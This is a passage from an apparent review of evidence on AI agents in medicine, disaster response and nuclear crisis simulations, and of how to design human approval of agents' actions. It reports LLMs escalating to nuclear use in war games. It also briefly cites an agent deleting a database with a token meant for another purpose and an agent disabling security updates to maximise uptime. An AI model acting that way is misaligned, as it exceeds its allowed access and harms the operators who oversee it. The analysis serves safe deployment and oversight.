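Xu and colleagues graded 29 clinical and administrative agents by the quality of the evidence behind them. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine were in the next grade, which covers simulations, benchmarks and early observation, and some of those relied on vendors' claims. None had a prospective study of its effect on clinical work or a randomised trial measuring patient outcomes. They describe the grades as measures of developmental readiness, not readiness for deployment.

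Li, Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortage. Only 12 of the 58 sources they reviewed evaluated agents in a strict sense. Safety and reliability were discussed in 41 sources, bias and fairness in 19, and human oversight in four. These counts reflect how often sources discussed each topic, not how common each problem is. Both searches ended in 2025, so neither covers most of the past year's systems.

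Two of the gaps matter particularly for bias and error propagation. Xu and colleagues found no standard tool for assessing bias in an agent's actions, as opposed to its predictions. They also say that an agent's behaviour can drift without any obvious change in its answers, for instance when it begins to skip a verification step in some runs. Detecting this drift requires records of the agent's behaviour over many runs, which most hospitals' monitoring does not keep.

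Kolbinger and Kather are more optimistic and judge such systems already close to clinical-grade maturity, although they accept that nobody has yet tested them prospectively. Ahn thinks current evidence supports limited decision support under human oversight but not autonomous clinical action. Ahn's view fits the evidence better, because both studies that Kolbinger and Kather rely on, the transplant committee and an oncology agent, used prepared case descriptions.

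Ahn recommends starting with silent trials, in which the agent writes orders for live cases but nobody carries them out. Clinicians treat the patients as usual, and reviewers later check whether any of the agent's orders would have done harm. If they find no harmful order among 3,000, a manageable number for a busy hospital, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000 (statisticians' "rule of three" gives an upper limit of 3/n with 95% confidence). To draw the same conclusion about patients who need an interpreter, the hospital would need 3,000 orders for those patients alone.

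## Agents in disaster response and national security crises

Crisis managers have few cases on which to test an agent. A region may have one major flood in ten years, while a busy hospital can collect 3,000 draft orders for a silent trial. Before they know the facts, crisis managers must also judge what is happening, who needs help, what to do first and when to escalate. Escalating could mean ordering an evacuation or calling in the army during a flood, or answering a hostile state's threat with a larger one.

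| Decision | What an AI system might do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Translate and summarise messages and field reports | Machine translation in real use since at least the 2010 Haiti earthquake; LLMs tested on stored texts |
| Who needs help, and who comes first? | Rate the urgency of each message | Tests on invented cases |
| What should the public be told? | Translate warnings and instructions | Tests on stored health texts |
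| When to escalate? | Suggest or compare options for officials | War games and multiple-choice tests |

None of the LLM studies behind this table observed an agent in a live disaster or a real confrontation between states. Many tested a model's answers to single questions. An agent might base its actions on such answers, but these tests don't show what it would do.

### Messages in thirty languages

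Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, compared four freely downloadable systems on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a human one. By their rule of thumb, a translation that scores below 20 loses much of the meaning, and one that scores above 35 is generally understandable. They consider a score of 40 adequate for working out what is happening and 50 for informing the public. The table gives the best score from any of the four systems.

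| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| Dari | 17.4 | 34.4 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| Amharic | 25.3 | 36.8 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 47.0 | 50.1 |

An emergency service using these systems would understand Tigrinya speakers better than the speakers would understand its instructions. On average, three of the four systems translated better into English than out of it, but some individual scores look wrong. For example, the dedicated translation model NLLB-200 scored 5.6 for translation into Latin American Spanish and 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde, which has far less written text to learn from.

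Ticona and Anastasopoulos also asked the small model Llama 3.2 to rate the urgency of 100 disaster scenarios on a six-step scale. They wrote the scenarios with help from ChatGPT and used NLLB-200 to translate them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2 rated a major gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "High" in Spanish, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic.

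These results may combine two errors. The Chinese version can be read as a leak of "atmosphere", so the translator may have removed the mention of danger before the message reached Llama. Llama probably could not read the Amharic version at all, since it scored 1.4 when translating Amharic into English. Larger models would probably do better. The researchers chose open models because aid organisations can afford them and run them without an internet connection.

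In 16 of the 30 languages, Llama failed to give a usable rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios. If an agent sorts its queue by urgency, someone has to decide where unrated messages go, because messages placed last during a flood might not be handled until it is over.

The researchers report that people, unlike the model, rated urgency consistently across languages. However, they tested only two native speakers for each of four languages, and the paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which percentages are for people and which are for the model. The gas-leak example is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison with people.

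A stronger model can understand a language and still treat its speakers differently. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea) to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated their severity similarly across languages, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, but it recommended an emergency room in 30% of English and Arabic runs and in no Japanese or Hindi runs.

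Wong attributes this to the model guessing the patient's country from the language. When the English message mentioned Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 6.7%. When messages in other languages mentioned a place in the United States, the rate rose by up to 76.7 percentage points, to well above the English rate without a location. Stating the location therefore changes the advice a great deal but does not make it equal across languages. With 30 runs, an observed rate of zero could reflect a true rate as high as 10%, and Wong tested only one set of symptoms. Still, an agent answering messages during a California wildfire could wrongly guess that a Japanese-speaking resident is in Japan.

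### People who do not report

Someone can check a wrongly rated message, but people who cannot send a message leave no record. Suppose a flood traps 1,000 households in each of two towns. In the first, 30% of them get a message out. In the second, the phone masts are down and most people speak a minority language, so only 6% do. The agent receives 300 messages from the first town and 60 from the second. If it cannot rate a third of the second town's messages, only 40 remain. Dividing the rescue teams in proportion to the rated messages would send 88% of them to the first town, although need is equal. As with the two heatwave districts, a feedback loop can then widen the gap, because teams file more reports from the town they visit.

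A statistician would correct for this by dividing the number of messages by the share of households able to report. For the second town, that gives 60 / 0.06 = 1,000 households. But nobody knows the true share during a flood. If it could be anywhere from 3% to 12%, the estimate could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000 households. For a town that sends no messages, the estimate is zero whatever share the statistician assumes.

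Reweighting messages cannot find a town that sends none. The operator needs a separate rule that treats silence from an inhabited place as unknown need and sends a drone or a team to look. Comparing messages with normal traffic would help trigger this rule, because a town that usually makes 20 emergency calls a day and suddenly makes none has probably lost its phones.

Written reports have similar gaps. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts evidence about relief measures from ReliefWeb, a United Nations library of humanitarian reports. It warns that uneven geographic coverage, the reporting organisations' incentives, and language can affect the results. The system attaches the supporting text to each finding and compares findings across disasters and sources. This can show when only one organisation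 makes a claim, but it cannot fill in missing information about a district that no organisation visited. The paper recommends human review and does not measure how large the bias is.

### Escalation in simulated crises

In a confrontation between states, officials also act on incomplete reports, and their opponent may be trying to mislead them. Governments have begun to try LLMs in this work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a news report that in 2023 the US Defense Department tested five LLMs on planning for a simulated conflict. By 2025, the US Air Force had a system called NIPRGPT that let its personnel experiment with generative AI. Neither example shows an LLM advising on an actual crisis.

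Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first simulations of what such a system might advise. Eight invented countries, all run by the same LLM, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate LLM summarised the consequences. All five GPT-4-generation models tested escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict, though nuclear attacks were rare.

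*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a harsher game. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. There were 21 games and 329 turns. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how many of those appearances reached each level, calculated from Payne's percentages.

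| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident or a misunderstanding. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, so one such replacement was enough to cause all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

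GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons much more often when it had a deadline, in all eight games with one compared with one of the six without. A tester who ran only games without deadlines would have judged it cautious. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

### Which country receives the advice

Other researchers have asked models single questions instead of having them play out a crisis. This shows less about how a crisis develops but allows many more comparisons. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios and varied the countries involved, which produced more than 66,000 questions.

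The models differed most on escalation. When given three options, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. With two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards force when the alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose a threat when that was an option.

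Much of the same team later tested eight newer models on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

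Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Together, the two options accounted for 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, their combined share averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical.

In the 2025 benchmark, models recommended more force to the United States than to China or Russia, but in the 2026 benchmark, models recommended the fewest nuclear options to the United States. Officials therefore cannot assume that a country pattern found in one test holds for another kind of decision. The results do not show a reversal, because the benchmarks tested different models and covered different weapons.

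These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan's stated policy threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models' answers mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Giving every country the same advice would ignore such policies. But if an analyst uses a model that exaggerates the danger to predict what North Korea will do, officials may respond to a threat that does not exist. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether a difference comes from knowledge of a country's policy or prejudice about the country.

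### Asking the same question five times

The nuclear benchmark also tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. In escalation scenarios, a model's five answers all matched for only 43% of questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

If a model gave its preferred answer 84% of the time on every question, all five answers would match only 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so the 43% figure is compatible with fairly consistent answers. Still, an answer that changes one time in six is a poor basis for advice on a decision about nuclear threats, and an official who asks only once will not know that the answer could have been different.

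Small changes to the question also had an effect. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for both GPT-5.2 and GLM. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models.

Asking a model each question several times and showing officials any disagreement among its answers would be an easy precaution. Consistent answers would not show that the advice is sound, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

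### Whether role-play predicts advice in office

A model that starts a nuclear war in a game might still give careful advice to a real minister. Games reward aggression because they must have a winner, and every one of Payne's games produced one. Rivera and colleagues cite research from long before LLMs in which heavily computerised war games led to nuclear use more often. The format may therefore cause some of the escalation. Rivera and colleagues also caution that their results depend on how they worded the prompts.

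Fixed answer options can also distort models' responses. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time. In the main test, Gemini and GLM had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, perhaps partly because the options did not include conditional cooperation.

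GPT-5.2 was tested in both the nuclear benchmark and Payne's game, so the results can be roughly compared. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to single questions, but in 9 of its 14 appearances in the game (64%). Some increase is expected because a game has many turns. At 2% a turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games of average length (16 turns). The observed rate is more than twice that, so the rival, the history of earlier moves or the scenario probably also made a difference. Tests using single questions may therefore underestimate how often a model would use nuclear weapons in a long crisis.

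Language may also matter. Both studies were in English, whereas *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines models that reason in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they did so.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) object that researchers have tested models without the simple precautions a competent user would take. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature.

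Their result shows that instructions matter, but it supports a weaker conclusion because the simulated countries still escalated to some extent with either precaution. The de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear actions to zero, but they had occurred in only about six in ten simulations without it. The score also rewards restraint in every situation, so it cannot show whether a country gave up something it needed to defend. The precaution works only if the user remembers to use it, which is less certain in an emergency.

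A more direct test would put groups of officials through a realistic crisis exercise, give only some groups a model's advice, and compare their decisions. It should use the complete system, including its instructions and documents. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an LLM is more likely to cause harm through the options and assessments it gives the people deciding.

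### Why ordinary testing falls short

Even a realistic exercise tests an agent on only one case. Suppose a region has records of 12 major floods and an agent makes acceptable decisions when tested on all of them. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, because an agent that failed that often would pass 12 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The 10,000 messages that each flood might produce aren't independent tests, because they all come from the same storm and the same broken roads. An LLM's training data may also have included accounts of the old floods and how they ended.

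Conditions change between crises. An agent can learn little from a 2005 flood about how people will ask for help when most of them use messaging apps, or about a valley where a new road has become the only way out. Sharma and Pursiainen add that the causes of some crises become clear only afterwards, and that others remain unclear even in hindsight. In those cases, reviewers may disagree about what the agent should have done.

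The historical record also tends to leave out the conflicting reports that arrived during the crisis. Suppose that during a flood, one resident posts at 9:00 that a bridge is open, and 12 others repeat the post. At 9:40, a police officer reports that the bridge has collapsed. An agent that counts reports will send ambulances to the bridge, even though all 13 posts rely on one person's older report. If officials later record only that the bridge collapsed, a test built from that record won't include the contradiction. Testers need the original messages in the order they arrived, including the ones that turned out to be false.

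### Agencies that do not share rules

Tests usually cover one organisation's system, but a large crisis involves many organisations. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, based on the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance. The flood examples in this section are illustrations.

| Tier | Common rules | Example in a flood | Who can correct a false report that a road is open? |
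|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | A county's call-taking and dispatch agents | The county |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | County, hospital and power-company agents use one map | Whoever the agreement names |
| Open environment | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Residents' own agents post and repeat reports online | Nobody can correct every copy |

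Risks from one tier carry over to the next, and with each tier an organisation controls less of the system. In the first tier, the county trusts an agent because it knows where the agent came from. In the second, it relies on the shared framework to establish that other organisations' agents can be trusted. In an open environment, it has to verify each message or distrust it.

Reid and colleagues note that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy there. A disaster can force that choice within hours. On the first morning, a county's agents may work only with each other. By evening, they may have to work with systems from the army and two neighbouring counties, and with requests for help that volunteers are collecting online. These systems may use the same term differently. For example, "priority 1" might mean a threat to life in the county's system and repair within four hours in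 the power company's. An agent that combines the two lists may then send a rescue boat to a substation, even if each system passed its own tests.

Before the flood, the organisations would have to agree on such definitions, on who may instruct another organisation's agent, and on who keeps the logs. Joint exercises could then test the agreement with planted contradictions, such as one agency reporting a road as open while another reports it as closed. Most of this is preparation for a problem that has barely begun, since agents still rarely coordinate deliberately, even within one organisation.

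Rival states would be in an open environment, with no authority above them to settle what happened. Payne's accident rule shows the danger. When an accident made a move more extreme, only the side that made it knew it was an accident, and the opponent had to respond without knowing this.

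## Deciding which actions need human approval

During a flood, an agent may read thousands of messages, update a map, draft warnings and dispatch boats in one afternoon. The boats would leave late if a person had to approve every step, but without any approval, a false report that a bridge is open could send ambulances onto it. The organisation therefore has to decide before the flood which actions need a person's approval.

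### A procedure

The operator begins by listing everything the agent's permissions allow, including actions nobody intends it to take. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token meant for managing web domains, so a list of intended actions would have missed the deletion. The list should also include entries that other software acts on, such as a priority field in a patient's record. The operator then removes any permission the agent doesn't need and rates the remaining actions on four points:

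- Severity: the worst harm a wrong action could plausibly do.
- Reversibility: whether someone could undo the action before the harm occurs.
- Speed: how long the action can wait before the delay does more harm than a mistake would.
- Noticeability: whether anyone would discover an error without relying on the agent's own account, and how soon.

An agent can act first and be reviewed later if its errors would be minor, or if someone would notice and undo them in time. A person should approve the action first if an error could do serious or lasting harm and the action can wait. If a reviewer could not judge the proposal from what the agent shows, the agent should only advise, so that a person has to examine the evidence and carry out the action.

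Some actions are dangerous to get wrong but cannot wait for human approval. People need to decide in advance how to handle these, by setting a fixed rule that conventional automation carries out.

In their guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Speed is also worth rating because approval may come too late, and so is noticeability, because a reversible mistake stays in place if nobody knows about it. The agencies also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that mistook a dangerous action for a routine one would not ask for approval.

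### Three examples

| | Drafting a flood alert | Isolating a hospital server | Shedding electrical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | None until someone sends it | Low for a training server, high for one that carries drug orders | High, both for shedding load wrongly and for failing to shed it |
| Reversibility | Complete before sending, very limited afterwards | Staff can reconnect the server, but a missed dose may do lasting harm | Power can return within hours, which may be too late for someone on a home ventilator |
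| Speed | Minutes | Minutes, if ransomware is spreading | Milliseconds to minutes |
| Would anyone notice an error? | Perhaps not, if the text is plausible | Yes, because the wards would call | They would notice the outage, but not that it was unnecessary |
| Assignment | Advice only | Approval first for clinical servers, later review for others | Fixed rule, with advice from the agent |

A draft alert has no effect until a person sends it. That person needs to check the place, time and instructions against a source other than the agent's summary. An official who doesn't read Tigrinya can't check the Tigrinya version, so the service needs a Tigrinya speaker or warnings that people translated in advance.

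For the hospital server, the operator has to weigh wrong isolations against delay. Let p be the share of the agent's requests that are wrong, q the share of those that a reviewer refuses, H the harm from a wrong isolation, and D the harm an intruder does while a correct request waits. Leaving aside the reviewer's time and any correct requests they refuse, approval reduces the total harm if:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × D

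Suppose 30% of an agent's requests to isolate a server are wrong, and each wrong isolation leaves the wards without service for 100 hours. When a request is right, the intruder does damage equivalent to 20 hours of lost service while the agent waits for approval. Requiring approval then helps only if the reviewer refuses more than about 47% of the wrong requests (0.7 × 20 divided by 0.3 × 100). That threshold would be lower if the reviewer were quicker or the server more important.

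Load-shedding sometimes has to happen within a fraction of a second. Engineers can decide beforehand which districts to disconnect, in what order, and which hospitals to spare, and automatic protection can then apply the rule. An agent could suggest changes to the rule, which engineers would test with a power-flow solver. In the slower case of the three-line grid, the operators have some minutes before the second line trips, so the agent could also recommend shedding 20 MW and let them decide.

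### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Their cyber agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, according to CISA (2026). They sort the risks into five categories, mostly with invented examples:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then use a procurement agent's access to approve payments.
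- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up, so that an outdated permission still applies hours later.
- Behaviour risks include reaching a goal in an unintended way, as when an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside systems, which can spread one component's failure to the rest.
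- Accountability risks arise when long chains of delegation and scattered logs hide which component caused an error.

The agencies list bias among the structural risks and warn that a limited understanding of how agents interact can "result in amplified bias and other cascading effects". They give no example or measurement. The experiments described earlier partly support the warning, because bias grew in most of the chains tested but shrank in some.

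Approving actions one at a time is a poor defence against this kind of bias. A reviewer might accept 50 individually reasonable ambulance dispatches without seeing that village calls waited longer than city calls.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But they also observe that agents already "support mission-critical capabilities", and CISA describes growing use of agents in mission-critical environments. The advice is partly compatible with this use, because even a power company has low-risk tasks, such as summarising maintenance logs. However, the guidance also contains controls for high-impact actions, including human approval for system resets and for deleting critical records, which an organisation would hardly need if it used agents only for low-risk tasks.

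The guidance therefore seems meant both for organisations that are about to adopt agents and for those that have already gone further than the agencies recommend. The agencies don't tell the second group whether to withdraw their agents. A cautious operator in that group could go back to letting agents only recommend high-impact actions, or take them only with human approval, while it gathers evidence.

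For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before a person gives approval. But if the agents share an error, their agreement could make the person less likely to question it.

The agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation lets an agent do more alone as evidence accumulates and less after failures. They don't specify how much evidence is enough to give an agent more autonomy. If reviewers accept 300 requests of one type without finding an error, the error rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, that limit rises to 2%. Requests from quiet weeks are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave during a ransomware attack.

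### Matching oversight to the sector

Sharma and Pursiainen are more specific than the agencies about which kind of oversight suits which work. They recommend full automation for tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing load within milliseconds, if the design and its safeguards ensure safety. They recommend a human on the loop, who can interrupt the system, for predictive maintenance and steady operation, and a human in the loop, who must approve its actions, for restoring or reconfiguring a service. For crises, they want a human in command, who sets the goals, limits and conditions for escalation.

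| Sector | Routine work | When the stakes are higher |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command during emergencies |
| Water, wastewater and digital infrastructure | On the loop for inspections | In the loop if an intervention affects safety or service |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic or ethically sensitive decisions |
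| Food | On the loop | In the loop if failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space | Fully automated or on the loop | In command for choices about the whole mission |

This table is about robots, drones and vehicles, so it applies to software agents only by analogy. The hospital server could belong to either health or digital infrastructure, and both rows suggest requiring human approval. The recommendation to fully automate load balancing doesn't distinguish an LLM agent from a purpose-built controller. An LLM takes longer than a few milliseconds to answer and may give a different answer to the same input, so it would not meet Sharma and Pursiainen's condition for full automation.

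Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to switch between modes as conditions change. In several sectors, this means that more actions need a person's approval in an emergency, when staff have the least time to give it. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that a stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, and they recommend systems that filter what people see. If an agent does the filtering, its bias also affects what the reviewer sees.

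### Whether people catch wrong advice

Human approval protects people only if reviewers reject wrong proposals. Researchers test this by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how often people follow the wrong advice. Most of these trials involve diagnosis rather than approval of an agent's actions, but the reviewer's task is similar.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who were offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants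 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 12-point average. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

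*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in Spain in which 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

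Closer attention may not fix the problem behind the 38.8%, because some cases mislead doctors and AI in the same way, so the doctor is not an independent check. Overall, the AI still helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

The trial that most closely resembles human approval of an agent's work is Microsoft's test of its own product. In Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails. Some saw the agent's verdicts. In each queue, one malicious email had a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email had a "malicious" verdict.

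| Agent's planted error | Analysts who saw the verdict and made the same error | Analysts without the agent who made that error |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. On the second type of error, analysts who saw the verdict refused it 46% of the time. If reviewers of the hospital agent did no better, they would fall just short of the 47% needed for approval to be worthwhile.

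Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it and the review takes time. This is reasonable if the agent rarely misses an attack. The result also supports having analysts check a sample of those emails without seeing the verdict, since analysts working alone missed far fewer attacks. An approval rule has a similar gap, because an agent that wrongly decides a server is safe makes no request, and nobody reviews the decision.

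Human reviewers don't reliably remove bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI system that was not programmed for fairness as one that was, according to a summary by EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected the decisions.

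### When people resist or reject advice

Automation bias is not universal. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, though the trial did not test how they responded to wrong advice.

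People can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An approval rule would not help if the people in charge overrode an agent's correct recommendation not to act.

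Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may explain this, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

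Experience seems to reduce reviewers' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving readers a reason to trust the rest. Graduated autonomy could have the same effect, because the organisation relaxes its checks just after a long run of good proposals.

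### Making approval work better

A second trial of AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display. Seventy-two doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, give or take about 6 points. The display depends on the other models detecting the error, which they may do less often when several models naturally make the same mistake than when researchers have planted it.

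Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For the hospital server, the reviewer would see the logs and the list of wards that use the server, record a decision, and then see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, so it suits a few serious actions better than a long queue.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Requiring a written explanation to refuse an action, but only one click to approve it, therefore encourages approval.

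Operators should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations made people more inclined to answer yes, although their overall performance did not change. To measure reviewers' performance, an operator can add false requests to the queue, as Bono did, and block them from taking effect. With 100 false requests and a true detection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

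### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) foresaw much of this problem in her work on industrial automation. She pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate, including monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her as saying that removing the easy parts of a job can make its difficult parts harder.

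In a hospital, an agent might handle 95% of security alerts and pass the confusing ones to an analyst. The analyst no longer sees the ordinary cases that would show what normal looks like, and loses practice at investigating. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a machine because it makes better decisions than people, then expecting a person to judge those decisions well.

Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, applies the argument to medical agents and suggests that human oversight may now be at its peak, because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and later ones may supervise work they never learned to do. The paper is an opinion piece and does not measure loss of skill.

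The contradiction is less serious when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, as in the earlier example of phoning the person who runs the backups. Handling some cases without the agent would help staff keep their skills, although those cases would take longer.

### When requests outnumber reviewers

If an agent sends 60 approval requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review, the requests fully occupy two reviewers. If a crisis triples the rate to 180 an hour, the reviewers still handle only 60, so the backlog grows by 120 an hour. After three hours it reaches 360 requests, and it doesn't shrink when the rate returns to 60, because new requests take up all of the reviewers' time.

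Two reviewers are too few even on a normal day, because the average load takes all their time. Requests arrive unevenly, so the reviewers would fall behind after each burst and have no spare time to catch up. With a third reviewer, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of just under a minute. In the crisis, six reviewers would be the bare minimum. If only two were available and they felt obliged to clear the queue, they would have 40 seconds for each request instead of two minutes, which would make them more reluctant to take on the extra work of refusing one.

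Two minutes may also be optimistic. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people were asked to oversee an AI system that graded tests. Most of them began by grading all the tests themselves. They later proposed checking only a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks and cases where lost points would make a student fail.

An operator can similarly use the severity and noticeability ratings to decide which requests reviewers see first. The agent should not set that order, because its bias against village calls would then also delay their approval. Staff could approve a whole plan at once, such as isolating up to 20 office laptops, and review anything outside it individually. They also have to decide in advance what happens to a request that nobody answers. Cancelling the request is safe if the agent proposed a deletion, but not if it proposed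 isolating a server during a real attack.

The Five Eyes agencies advise that an agent should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. More cases are uncertain in a crisis, so this safeguard lengthens the queue for human review. Operators need to include those referrals when they estimate how many reviewers to have on call.

### What EU law requires

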